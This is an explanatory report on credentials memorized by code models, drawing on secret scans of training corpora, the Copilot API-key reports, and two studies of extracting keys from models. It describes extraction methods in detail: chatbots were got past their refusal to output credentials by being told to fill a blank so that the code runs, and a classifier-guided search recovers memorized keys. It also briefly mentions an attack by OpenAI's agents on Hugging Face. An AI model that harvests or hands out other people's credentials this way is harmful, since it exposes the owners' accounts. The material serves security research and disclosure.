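# Real credentials memorized by code models and their detection by secret scanners

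## Credentials in public code and in the data that trains code models

A credential is a string of characters that grants access to a service, such as a password, an API key or an access token. Programs need credentials to reach databases, payment systems and cloud servers. Programmers often write them directly into source code, and many then publish that code. Code models, the language models that write and complete programs, learn from billions of files of published code and reproduce some of the credentials in those files when they generate code. Secret scanners are programs that search text or code for credentials. Companies use them to catch leaks by their own programmers, and researchers have begun to run them on model training data.

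Any string of this sort raises three questions that have to be answered separately: whether it looks like a credential, whether it occurred in the training data, and whether the service that issued it still accepts it. A model can generate a string in the correct key format that no service ever issued, and it can reproduce a real key that the owner cancelled years ago.

### What credentials are and why they end up in code

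An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program may send to another. An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer. The customer's program attaches the key to each request, and the service uses it to decide what to allow and whom to bill. An access token is similar but usually stands for one user's login and carries a list of permissions. A token for GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, may let its holder read, change or delete a project. Programs use passwords mostly to log in to databases. A private key is one half of a mathematically linked pair. The holder signs a message with it, and the service checks the signature against the public half. A connection string combines an address, a user name and a password in one line, as in `postgres://appuser:PASSWORD@db.example.com/orders`. Most services check little besides the credential,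 so anyone who copies it gets the same access.

Writing a credential directly into the code ("hardcoding" it) is the quickest way to get a program running. It is safer to keep it outside the code, for example in an environment variable, a value that the operating system passes to the program when it starts. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, found nearly 1,500 different keys for Mailchimp, a newsletter service, hardcoded in the forms and scripts of public web pages, where any visitor can read them. One page contained 17 working Slack webhooks, which are addresses that let anyone who knows them post to a Slack channel. The site's live chat sorted messages by topic into 17 channels, and the developers had hardcoded the webhook for each channel.

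The security firm GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new hardcoded credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*. Many of the fastest-growing types of credentials belong to AI services, and commits written with an AI assistant exposed credentials at a higher rate than other commits.

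A programmer who notices a credential in public code usually deletes the line. That does little, because Git, which most programmers use to store their work, keeps every earlier version of every file. A repository contains a project's files and this history, and anyone who copies it normally gets both. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured how much the history repeats. In a random sample of 306 active public repositories, all file versions together were typically 19 times the size of the current code. In a set of 25 mature projects, they were typically 89 times the size. The history repeats so much because each edit changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the file in place. A password that sits in a settings file through thirty versions is still in all thirty after someone removes it from the next.

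Removing a leaked credential from a repository does not disable it. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes a scan of the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket in the fall of 2025 that found about 22,000 live credentials. Most of the owners who tried to fix the leak had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten its history. The credential still works until the service that issued it revokes it, and others may already have copies.

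A leaked credential can keep working after the repository that exposed it is taken offline. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on May 18 that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept a public GitHub repository with credentials to several highly privileged government cloud accounts. The repository went offline within hours. Two days later, according to *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported It Leaked*, a private key from it still gave write access to the agency's entire GitHub organization.

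Most owners of leaked keys seem not to act. IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* reports a test of 10,616 leaked keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, that had become public since August 2022. In August 2026, 88% of them still worked. The testers could examine the accounts for 2,903 keys, and only 398 of those keys had a newer one beside them, the usual sign that an owner has started to replace a leaked key.

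### What a model keeps of its training data

A code model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of one. During training, developers feed it text from a large collection (a corpus), compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the network's numerical weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over billions of these steps, the model mostly learns general patterns, such as the grammar of a programming language or the usual way to open a file, but it also learns some passages verbatim. Researchers say that a model has memorized a passage if it reproduces the passage exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that memorization is more likely when the data contains more copies of the passage, the model is larger, or the prompt includes more of the original context.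 Chopra cites one earlier result in which memorization rises faster than in proportion to the number of copies and another in which it rises with the logarithm of that number. Under either relationship, a string that occurs only once is the least likely to be memorized.

How often a credential repeats in a corpus therefore matters, and this depends on how developers build the corpus. Older code corpora hold one version of each repository. Newer ones also include commit history, because developers want models to learn how programmers change code. The training data of StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, included 64 GB of commits, and Seed-Coder's included about 100 billion tokens of commits. A corpus that contains every version of the file in the example above contains thirty copies of the password.

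Developers reduce such repetition by deduplication. The common method estimates how much text two files share, groups files that overlap heavily and keeps one from each group. Chopra ran the released script of BigCode, the open research collaboration behind StarCoder, across whole histories, and it cut the 19 copies to about two. The script ignores dates, so it kept the current version for only 40 to 52% of files. Sorting the versions newest first raised that share to 94%. Chopra did not look at credentials, but a key that its owner has removed from the current file can still enter training through an older version that the script kept.

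### Counting the live credentials

The best evidence that training corpora contain real credentials comes from one company, Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog. Its staff have scanned three large bodies of public data in the same way. TruffleHog finds strings that look like credentials and tries each one against the service that would have issued it. The counts include only strings that the service accepted.

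| Data | Scan by | Amount | Live credentials, each counted once | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, archive of December 2024 | Leon | 2.67 billion web pages, 400 terabytes | 11,908 | 63% on more than one page |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Ayrey | 186.9 million files, 7.6 petabytes | 221,303 | 44% in more than one dataset |
| The Stack v3 | Truffle Security | 224.6 million repositories | 543,699 | 1,103,438 separate exposures |

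Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many developers of language models use. Leon scanned one archive from Common Crawl, which DeepSeek also uses, but the company has not made public which pages it selected. His title refers to DeepSeek's training data, but his scan cannot establish that the pages he searched were part of it.

The largest of the three counts comes from Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (September 29, 2026). Truffle Security looked for credentials in The Stack v3, a copy of public GitHub repositories that Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, assembled for training code models. The crawl for the dataset ended on August 7, 2025. Truffle Security tested the candidate credentials almost a year later, on July 27 and 28, 2026, and 543,699 still worked. The largest groups were Google Cloud service account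 credentials (69,041), MongoDB database connection strings (51,067) and Google API keys (33,343). The smallest count, in Cybernews' *Hackers have it too easy*, lists 6,819 AWS keys and 260 GitHub tokens.

The figure undercounts the credentials leaked on GitHub. The crawl took each repository's default branch, the main line of work, as it stood on one day, so it missed keys that had been deleted by then but remain in the history. The documentation for Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* lists further omissions, including binary files, files above 5 megabytes and files under licenses that restrict reuse. Cybernews reports that Truffle Security also left out more than three million Google keys because Google intends keys for services such as Maps to be visible in web pages.

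A snapshot does not record when a line first appeared, so the company dated each leak by when the file last changed. If the same key occurred in several files, it used the earliest date. This method underestimates a leak's age if someone edited the file after the key was added. By this measure, the median live credential had been public for 784 days. One in ten had been public for more than 6.3 years, and an AWS key in a file from November 2009 still worked.

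The median age of 784 days describes only credentials that still worked when tested, and the typical leaked key may well stop working sooner. The crawl had closed 354 days before the test, so no credential in the corpus could be younger than that. The median also leaves out keys that their owners cancelled within a week of the leak.

Truffle Security also reports that the problem is growing. For each year, it divided the number of live credentials by the number of files last changed in that year. The rate rose from 3.72 per million files in 2014 to 9.54 in 2022, 11.09 in 2023 and 11.62 in the first seven months of 2025. This calculation corrects for the growth of GitHub, since the corpus has 451 million files from 2014 and 10.4 billion from 2024, but not for the age of the credentials. By the time of the test in 2026, a key from 2014 had had twelve years in which its owner might cancel it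 or the service might close, while a key from 2025 had had about one. The early years would therefore show fewer live credentials per file even if programmers had leaked keys at a constant rate.

New products also skew the curve toward recent years. According to Cybernews, the median live key for Gemini, Google's AI model, leaked in February 2025, and such keys did not exist a decade earlier. The level of the rate is uncertain too, because the file counts disagree. Truffle Security gives 58.5 billion files, whereas Hugging Face gives 43.9 billion entries, of which 28.3 billion are listed without any text to scan. If Truffle Security divided by all listed files, the rate per readable file is several times higher.

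The dates show that the leaks have not stopped. In February 2024 GitHub turned on push protection by default for public repositories, a check that blocks uploads containing a recognized credential. Of the live credentials, 199,843 date from after that change. Slightly more than half of all live credentials are of types that the default check does not block.

### How one leak spreads through many datasets

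The scan of Hugging Face's datasets also shows copying. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a scan of roughly 815,000 dataset repositories, of which about 670,000 finished without errors. The post circulates with a date of June 1, 2026, but that is too early for the current text, because it mentions the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which became public in July. Truffle Security's blog, *The Dig*, also lists the post between its release notes for July and August.

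The 221,303 live credentials were in 6,003 datasets. Ayrey found 19,380 of them in ten or more datasets each, and 99.3% of these had passed through a few large scraped collections such as The Stack or Common Crawl. Public code is collected once, then others filter, mix and republish it with the keys still in it. Two almost identical uploads of one code dataset shared all 19,977 of their live keys. The totals in the table therefore overlap to an unknown degree and cannot be added together.

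The extreme case began in a chat rather than a repository, when a user pasted a key for Infura, a service for blockchain applications, into ChatGPT. WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, included the conversation, and other people used the collection to build their own datasets. Ayrey found the key in 1,131 datasets, at 10,162 places in their files. An AWS key belonging to a Brazilian lending company spread in a similar way through another chat collection, which others had copied about 18 times.

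Many of the credentials give access to nothing of value. Database names like "test" and "myfirstdatabase" suggest tutorials and hobby projects, and the median MongoDB database held 2.8 megabytes. But the largest held 617.7 gigabytes, and the scan also found 8,557 live keys for Google service accounts, 11,496 for AI providers and 349 GitHub tokens. Of those tokens, 223 gave full write access to their owners' repositories, and some of the owners maintain software that millions of people install. The researchers measured this access by querying each service only for permissions and sizes, without reading or changing the stored data.

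Truffle Security sells a commercial edition of TruffleHog, so it benefits from the publicity when it reports many leaked keys. But the corpora are public and the basic scanner is open source, so a skeptic could repeat most of the work. A skeptic could not repeat the test of which keys still worked on a given day, because keys expire and owners cancel them. The company also helped service providers revoke several thousand keys after the Common Crawl scan. Its figures vary between scans. Ayrey counts 3,343 AWS keys on Hugging Face that passed an identity check, while the August figure in IT Pro is 8,482.

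### What the makers of corpora remove before training

Crawled code usually goes through some cleaning before training, and the number of live keys in the raw data does not measure how thorough that cleaning was. Hugging Face publishes The Stack v3 in two editions. The 224 million repositories that Truffle Security scanned match the raw edition. Its makers warn that the files may contain credentials and API keys, and that anyone who trains on them must do the redaction. The training edition has 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories, compared with 113.7 terabytes in the raw edition.

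According to Hugging Face, the makers of the training edition keep one file from each group of near-duplicates, choosing the one from the repository with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks). They drop files that look machine-generated or consist mostly of encoded data, and they strip the recorded outputs from notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). Then they run StarPII, a model that finds names, email addresses, IP addresses, keys and passwords in code, and replace each one with a marker such as "key" or "password". They warn that the detection is imperfect and that keys may remain, but they don't give a miss rate.

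The practice of redacting credentials before training goes back to the first StarCoder. According to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, BigCode's researchers redacted the text because they feared the model might reproduce tokens or passwords together with the names or addresses they belonged to, and because nobody knew a reliable way to remove a particular fact from a trained model. To build a detector, they had 1,399 crowd workers mark keys, passwords and personal details in code by hand for Hugging Face's *PII dataset*. A member of the team behind StarCoder2, the successor model, wrote on Hugging Face that they had removed API keys before training. The same person wrote that the original files in the public archive they used still contained the keys, so anyone who rebuilds the corpus from that archive will get them too.

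Other projects use a secret scanner to remove credentials. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran TruffleHog over its dataset of conversations between programmers and coding agents before releasing it.

Many training datasets do not get this kind of cleaning, or the cleaning misses many credentials. Ayrey counted 51,571 different live keys in The Stack and its derivatives on Hugging Face, and 28,110 in the Dolma corpora, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes and developers have used to train open models. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot count the live keys in it.

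Ayrey also writes that leaked keys end up "folded into model weights," but his scan did not involve a model, so it cannot support that claim. Research on memorization suggests that most of these strings leave no recoverable trace. The Stack v3 has on average about two exposures per live credential, and deduplication removes some of those before training. Widely copied keys are the main concern. Leon found one key for Walk Score, a service that rates neighborhoods, 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Deduplication compares whole files, so copies of such a key remain when the pages containing them differ enough.

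Inactive keys and dummy values also affect what a model learns. Leon points out that a model cannot tell a live key from a revoked one during training, and every example of a hardcoded key, working or not, makes the model more likely to write one. The key it writes can be a new string that looks just like a memorized one. To tell the two apart, researchers have to extract strings from a model and search for them in public code.

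## Plausible, memorized and working keys: the test of Copilot and five other tools

GitHub announced Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types, on June 29, 2021. At the time, it ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, including public repositories on GitHub. Within about a week, programmers were reporting that Copilot suggested working API keys. GitHub's chief executive replied that Copilot had made up almost all of the keys. Two years later, researchers in Hong Kong and Zhuhai tested Copilot and five other tools on 900 files to find out how many of the suggested keys were copies.

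### The reports of 2021 and GitHub's reply

*3 Weeks into the GitHub CoPilot secrets leak* (Nahum, 2021) credits the first report to Sam Nguyen, an engineer at the email company SendGrid, who asked Copilot for secret keys and filed a bug report with a screenshot of its suggestions. *GitHub Copilot AI Is Leaking Functional API Keys* (Kulkarni) counts at least four keys in the screenshot. Fossbytes' *GitHub Copilot AI Is Generating And Giving Out Functional API Keys* says the keys were "valid and still functional." None of the three articles describes anyone trying the keys, and a screenshot can show only that the strings look right.

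Another programmer, Linus Groh, did try a key that Copilot suggested. It was part of a link to an Airbnb staging server, where a company tests a new version of its site before release. In a post that *GitHub Copilot and API Keys* (2021) quotes, Groh wrote that the key worked and that it stopped working when he changed it. Some servers ignore the key and answer any request, but Groh's result suggests that this one checked it. A model has almost no chance of guessing such a string, so Copilot had probably learned it from existing code. Groh did not know how Copilot got the key, but he suggested that Airbnb had made it public, by mistake or on purpose, or that GitHub was training on private code.

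Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, replied to Nguyen's report that the secrets were "almost entirely fictional, synthesized from the training data," as quoted by Kulkarni. GitHub later gave the same explanation for personal details in Copilot's suggestions. The company's *Your AI pair programmer* page, archived in December 2022, describes an engineer who typed "My name is Mona and my birthdate is." Copilot completed the sentence with December 12, which was not her birthday. Friedman's "almost" means that some keys may have been real, but neither statement includes a number.

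To measure how often Copilot copied code in general, GitHub (2021) took 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial with nearly 300 employees and searched for passages that also occurred in the training data. It reported 41 cases of recitation, or about one for every ten weeks that a programmer used the tool. By late 2022, the company said that around 1% of suggestions contained a matching passage of more than about 150 characters. That figure is a poor measure of how often Copilot reproduces keys, because the ID of an AWS key has 20 characters and could appear in otherwise new code without producing a match of 150 characters.

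### Plausible, memorized, invented and live keys

Nguyen's screenshot, Groh's link and Friedman's reply concern different properties of a string, and words like "real," "valid" and "functional" blur them.

A plausible key is a string that has the right format for some type of credential, passes a test for randomness, and contains no telltale words such as EXAMPLE. Anyone can check this from the string alone.

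A memorized key is a credential from a model's training data that the model outputs. Establishing that a key was memorized requires searching the training data for the same string or, if the developer keeps the data private, searching public code.

An invented key is a string in credential format that the model made up and that no service ever issued.

As in the scans of public code, a live key is a credential that the issuing service still accepts when tested.

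The examples below show how these properties come apart.

| What the model emits | Plausible? | Memorized? | Live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AKIA," the prefix of an AWS key ID, and 16 characters that the model made up | Yes | No, invented | No |
| A GitHub token from a public repository whose owner has since revoked it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A password such as `summer2019` from a public settings file | No | Yes | Perhaps |
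| A working key that the programmer typed a few lines above the cursor | Yes | No, copied from the prompt | Yes |
| A test key that a company prints in its public documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it protects nothing |

A coding assistant reads the code around the cursor and can repeat a key it finds there. Researchers therefore have to remove such keys from the prompt before they can conclude that the model memorized a key from its training data.

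### Nine hundred files with the key removed

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated whether code completion tools emit credentials from their training data. A direct test would give a tool a passage from its training data, cut off just before a credential, and check whether the tool completes it correctly. Because the companies behind the tools do not publish their training data, the researchers used public files on GitHub instead, reasoning that much of the data came from there.

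The researchers chose 18 types of credentials from GitHub's list for its own secret scanner. For each type, they wrote a regular expression describing the credential's format. The pattern for an AWS key ID, for instance, is the prefix AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Most services do not publish their formats, so one researcher generated ten credentials at each service and worked out the pattern, and a second checked it. In the samples of matched files that they inspected, an average of 99.2% of the matches were correct.

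They searched GitHub with these patterns and collected 80 files for each type. They discarded false matches and drew 50 files per type at random, which gave 900 files. About two thirds were in JavaScript, PHP or Python, and they ranged from 4 to 8,158 lines. In each file they found the first credential and deleted everything from its first character to the end of the line. For example, `aws_key: 'AKIA...'` became `aws_key:`, with the rest of the program still above and below it. They also removed any other credential that their patterns recognized, so that the tool could not copy one from elsewhere in the file. Then they placed the cursor in the gap and asked the tool to complete the line.

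The researchers tested the two commercial assistants, Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, in July 2023 through code-editor plugins. They turned off Copilot's optional filter for suggestions that match public code, since an attacker would do the same. Copilot offered up to ten suggestions for each gap, while CodeWhisperer offered one. In February 2024 they added two open models, Meta's Code Llama with 13 billion parameters and Stability AI's Stable Code with 3 billion, and two chatbots, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

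The chatbots needed extra instructions because their developers train them to withhold harmful content such as credentials. The researchers replaced the credential with a blank and told each chatbot to fill it with a string that would make the code complete and runnable. They also specified the string's first characters and its length.

The researchers then ran every suggestion through four filters, which checked its format and randomness and looked for repeated or consecutive characters and for English words. They called a string that passed all four a plausible secret and searched for it on GitHub.

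| Tool | Suggestions | Plausible keys | Also found on GitHub | Share of plausible keys found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 7.4% |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 14.0% |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 | 24.0% |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 | 21.2% |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 | 1.8% |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 | 4.2% |

In a second table, Huang and colleagues give 444 plausible keys for Gemini and 94 for ChatGPT, a difference too small to matter.

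All six tools produced some strings that were already on GitHub, so this behavior is not specific to Copilot. But the table does not reliably show which tool memorizes most. Copilot had up to ten attempts at each file, which accounts for part of its lead in the absolute counts. Stable Code gave only 70 suggestions for 900 files, and its 21.2% is based on 11 strings.

Gemini's results show that a model can produce plausible keys without having memorized them. It had the highest share of plausible suggestions, 81%, but the lowest share of those plausible strings found on GitHub. Its instructions contained the prefix and the length, so it only had to add enough random-looking characters to pass the filters.

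### The claim that a third of Copilot's suggestions were valid keys

The best-known figure from the experiment is that 33.2% of Copilot's suggestions were valid keys. It comes from a summary by the security firm GitGuardian, which divided 2,702 by 8,127 and called the result the "valid rate." Security Boulevard also published the summary in October 2023 as *Yes, GitHub's Copilot can Leak (Real) Secrets*.

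The arithmetic is right, but "valid" here means only that a string passed the four filters. GitGuardian warned that such a secret might not be real, and repeating the figure without that warning wrongly implies that the plausible keys work. Of Copilot's 8,127 suggestions, 33.2% were plausible keys and 2.5% were strings that the researchers also found on GitHub, but they did not measure what share still worked.

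The 33.2% depends on how many suggestions one counts. When Huang and colleagues took only Copilot's top-ranked suggestion for each file, 46% were plausible. The share also differs between types of credentials. Over all ten suggestions, it was 82% for test keys from Midtrans, an online payment company, 8% for the keys that the payment company Stripe issues for real transactions, and below half a percent for AWS key IDs.

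### Strong and weak memorization

The researchers divide the strings they found on GitHub into two groups. They call it strong memorization when a tool filled the gap with the exact key they had deleted from that file, and weak memorization when it produced a different key that they found in another public file.

The formal definition of memorization also takes into account the code around the gap. In this definition, *p₁* is the code before the gap, *p₂* is the code after it, *s* is the string the tool emits and *D* is the training data. Memorization is strong if *D* contains the whole sequence *p₁ s p₂*, and weak if *D* contains *s* but not that sequence. Since the researchers could not search *D*, they used GitHub search to decide whether *s* was in it, and compared *s* with the deleted key to distinguish strong from weak memorization.

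Copilot produced 103 strongly memorized keys and 97 weakly memorized ones. The other five tools together produced 30 and 35, respectively. Copilot therefore restored the deleted key in at most 103 of the 900 files, or 11%. CodeWhisperer, with one attempt per file, restored it in 11 files, or 1.2%.

Weak memorization is more worrying for a key's owner than strong memorization. To extract a strongly memorized key, an attacker needs the surrounding code, and anyone who has that code from GitHub can usually read the key there too. A weakly memorized key can appear in an unrelated project, to a programmer who has never seen the original file. Similarly, Groh could not tell where his Airbnb link came from.

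A tool can fill in a file's deleted key even if its model never processed that file. For example, thousands of programmers may have copied the same key from a tutorial. If one of their files is among the 900 and the tool fills in that key, the result counts as strong memorization, although the model may have learned the key from another copy. Some of the 103 keys may be of this sort.

Huang and colleagues also wrote 90 short prompts by hand, five for each type, to see whether the files from GitHub made a difference. With these prompts, 13% of Copilot's suggestions were plausible, compared with 33% for the files. They found 8 of the 103 plausible strings on GitHub, about the same share as for the files. The original code around the gap thus made Copilot more likely to write something in the form of a key, but didn't make that string more likely to be a copy. Copilot can evidently emit memorized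 keys without any of the original code in the prompt. Of the other five tools, only Code Llama produced a match from the handwritten prompts, and only one. Gemini gave 179 plausible strings in this part of the test, and the other four tools gave few.

File length also seems to matter. For Copilot and CodeWhisperer, files that led to strong memorization tended to be longer than those that led to no memorized key, which agrees with what Carlini and colleagues found about longer prompts. The evidence is weak, though. The researchers accepted a significance level of 0.10 and compared six measures of length across three pairs of groups for each tool, so some differences could be due to chance. Their account of how weak memorization compares with the other two groups also conflicts with their own test labels.

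### Why a match on GitHub is not a coincidence

A tool that invents keys could in principle hit on one that exists. Among the formats in the study, AWS key IDs leave comparatively little room for variety, so they make a good test of this possibility. The prefix AKIA is fixed. Each of the 16 characters after it is one of 26 capital letters or 10 digits, which gives

$$36^{16} \approx 8 \times 10^{24}$$

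possible endings. Suppose that public code on GitHub contained a billion different AWS key IDs, which is certainly far too many. An invented ID would then match one of them with a probability of

$$\frac{10^{9}}{8 \times 10^{24}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-16}.$$

If all 2,702 of Copilot's plausible strings had been AWS key IDs, we would expect about 3 × 10⁻¹³ matches by chance, but the search found 200. A chance match is even less likely for the Stripe keys in the study, which have 24 random characters from an alphabet of 62, or about 10⁴³ possibilities.

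If a service picks its keys at random, a model's tendency to prefer certain letters or repeat itself does not change the expected number of chance matches, because every string is equally likely to be a real key. A service may also leave many combinations unused, and a model could learn to avoid them. But even if AWS used only one in a million of the possible endings and the model guessed only among those, the expected number of chance matches would still be below one millionth.

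The calculation does not cover keys that were not generated at random. A programmer who needs a dummy key may type a string that a model would also generate. The four filters remove the obvious cases, such as AKIAXXXXXXXXXXXXXXXX. Copilot itself could also have been a source of false matches, since it had been available for two years when the test took place. If Copilot invented a key in 2022, a programmer published the code on GitHub by 2023, and Copilot generated the key again in similar code during the test, the invented key would count as memorized. How often this happened is unknown, but it probably explains few of the 200 matches, because Copilot would have had to produce the same random-looking string twice.

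### The two keys that worked

Huang and colleagues tried only three types of credentials against the issuing services: Stripe test keys, Midtrans sandbox keys and Flutterwave test keys. All three are for payment companies' test environments, where developers can simulate payments without moving money. The researchers sent each key to its service and read only the status code of the reply, which shows whether the service accepted the key. They did not try the other 15 types because using a stranger's key can mean entering that person's account.

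Two of the keys worked, and both were Stripe test keys. Five of the six tools generated one of them, and four generated the other. The researchers traced both to Stripe's documentation, which offers them as examples for anyone to use. The keys were plausible, memorized and working, but they protected nothing. The researchers concluded that the leak posed no substantial security risk and did not need coordinated disclosure.

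Developers often copy examples from documentation into their own code, which probably explains why these two keys came up so often. The two keys account for at least nine of the 265 matches across the six tools, so the matches in the table are not all different keys.

The paper's abstract mentions "two valid credentials" but omits that they are public examples, so a reader could easily take them for customers' private keys. The researchers found no live key that belonged to a private owner, but they could hardly have found one, because they never tried the types of key that would open a private account or move real money. Scans of public code have found that many leaked keys stay active for years, which suggests that some of the untested matches would have worked. Groh's Airbnb key is the only case in these reports where someone tried a key that was not a known public example and found that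 it worked.

### What the 200 matches can and cannot establish

Huang and colleagues call their count of memorized keys a lower bound. GitHub's code search, like the crawl for The Stack v3, covers only the current default branch of each repository. If a model learned a key from another branch, an older version of a file or a repository that has since gone offline, the search misses it and the key looks invented.

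Many of the matches may be harmless, so the lower bound on memorized strings does not set a lower bound on dangerous leaks. Four of the 18 types are keys for test environments. The paper lists one of these as a live secret key from Flutterwave, but its prefix, FLWPUBK_TEST, suggests a public test key. If Copilot gave about the same number of suggestions for each type, these four account for roughly 40% of its plausible strings. Six more types normally work only when paired with a second string. They include AWS key IDs and the client IDs that Google issues to apps; the client IDs are considered safe to publish on their own. The remaining eight types, including GitHub tokens and Stripe's keys for real payments, usually grant access by themselves. The paper does not break the 200 matches down by type, so anywhere from none to most of them could be useful to an attacker.

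Another limit is that the method can confirm a key is memorized only if the key is still public, in which case an attacker could find it with the same GitHub search, without a model. A model adds a new danger when its training data contained a key that the owner later deleted from public code without revoking it. The study cannot tell such keys from invented ones, because both would be among the 2,502 plausible strings from Copilot that the search did not find.

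The rates describe products that have since changed. By 2026, Copilot subscribers could choose far newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7, according to Willison's *16 posts tagged “github-copilot”*, and the chatbots in the test are several generations old. Newer models are usually larger, which makes memorization more likely, but some developers now remove credentials from their data before training, which makes it less likely. Copilot's 2023 rate of 7.4% could therefore be too high or too low for today's tools.

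## How remembered keys differ from invented ones inside the model, and what later studies found

Huang and colleagues could not tell invented keys from memorized ones that had since disappeared from GitHub. The two kinds of key differ in the probabilities a model computes while writing them. Researchers can read these probabilities in open models, which anyone can download and run.

### Next-token probabilities

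To predict the next token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and these probabilities add up to 1. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that a key consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and that $c$ is the code before it. The probability of the whole key is the product of the probabilities at each step:

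$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Services generate most keys at random, so the earlier characters of a key don't help predict the next one. A Google API key, for example, is the prefix AIza followed by 35 characters from an alphabet of 64. If the key was not in the training data, a model has no basis for assigning the correct next character a probability above 1/64, or about 1.6%, whereas a model that has memorized the key can assign that character a probability near 100%.

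These differences multiply. At 1/64 per character, the probability of one particular key is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{64}\right)^{35} \approx 6 \times 10^{-64}.$$

A memorized key might instead consist of 20 tokens, five with a probability of 0.2 and fifteen with a probability of 0.95. The model would then write exactly that key about once in 7,000 attempts.

### Real and fake keys from StarCoder2

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, measured these probabilities in the 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2. They collected public code files containing six types of credentials, took 400 files of each type, and had the model complete each key from a few lines of the code before it. They used beam search, which follows several partial strings at once (five in this study) and returns the one with the highest overall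 probability.

They called a completed key real if the service that issues such keys accepted it. If they could not confirm a key this way, they searched for it on GitHub and counted it as real if it was there and was not an obvious usage example. Their real keys are therefore memorized, though only some are live, and their fake keys are mostly invented.

The comparison used 311 real keys and 311 fake ones. Each group had 100 Google API keys, 100 Stripe test keys, 100 Tencent Cloud key IDs, and 11 client IDs that Google issues to apps. The model produced no real keys of the other two types, Slack webhooks and Alibaba Cloud key IDs.

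In the real Google keys, roughly the first five tokens had fairly low probabilities. The probabilities then rose quickly, and by the tenth token they were above 0.9 for the 100 real keys. In the fake keys, many of the tenth-token probabilities were between 0 and 0.9. The other key types followed the same pattern.

Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the string matching a memorized sequence as it grows. A model may have memorized many Google keys, which all begin alike, so at first many of them fit. Four random characters allow 64⁴, or about 17 million, combinations, so after four characters usually only one memorized key still fits, and the rest of that key was in the training data.

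When a model invents a key, it has no memorized sequence to follow. In one example from the paper, the first five tokens after AIza had probabilities of 0.99, 0.18, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03. The first value is probably high because Google's keys nearly always continue with "Sy". After that, the model had little basis for preferring one character to another.

The probabilities in invented keys scatter instead of staying near 1/64 because models tend to repeat themselves. Once a model has written "2-2-2-", another 2 becomes likely, although a real key would rarely continue that way. A single high-probability token is weak evidence of memorization. A long run of high-probability tokens is much stronger evidence, unless the string is repetitive.

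In real keys, the chosen token also usually had a large lead over the runner-up, while in fake keys the two were often close. Real keys came out in fewer, longer tokens as well. This is probably because the tokenizer splits a given string the same way each time it occurs in the training data, and a model that reproduces the string reproduces those tokens. In an invented key, no multi-character token stands out, so the model often picks single characters.

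A programmer using a coding assistant doesn't see these internal differences. The assistant displays only the output tokens, and memorized and invented keys both look like random strings of the right length. Commercial services usually also hide the token probabilities from customers.

### How well the signal carries over to other models

Nie and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the StarCoder2 keys. It took four inputs for each token: its position in the key, the average probability so far, the lead over the runner-up token, and whether the string was becoming more repetitive. They then used it to classify each token in keys from five open models as belonging to a real key or not. In the table, precision is the share of tokens marked as real that came from real keys, and recall is the share of tokens from real keys that the classifier marked as real.

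| Model | Parameters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Code | 3 billion | 63% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | 47% | 93% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 7 billion | 90% | 67% |
| Code Llama | 13 billion | 81% | 93% |
| StarCoder2 | 15 billion | 90% | 95% |

The classifier did best on StarCoder2, the model that had supplied its training examples. On DeepSeek-Coder, more than half of its marks were wrong. Nie and colleagues traced the errors to a placeholder Tencent Cloud key ending in EXAMPLE, which DeepSeek-Coder had memorized and therefore assigned high probabilities. The probabilities can show that a model has memorized a string, but someone still has to check whether the string is a credential and whether it works.

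### Counting memorized keys in five open models

The researchers also used the classifier during generation to raise the probability of tokens that looked like parts of a memorized key. They compared this guided search with plain beam search and with the method from the Copilot test. They ran all three methods on the same 1,200 files they had set aside earlier, 200 for each of the six types. They did this with five models, so each method had 6,000 attempts.

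| Method | Share of attempts that gave a plausible key | Real keys |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Huang and colleagues | 10.98% | 230 |
| Beam search | 23.60% | 845 |
| Guided search | 44.74% | 1,076 |

The guided search found 1,076 real keys, up from 230 with the earlier method, but most of that gain came with beam search, which needs no classifier. The search also blocked characters that the key's format doesn't allow, and it found 907 real keys when run without the classifier. The token-level signal therefore added 169 keys, or 19%, which is useful but much smaller than the overall gain.

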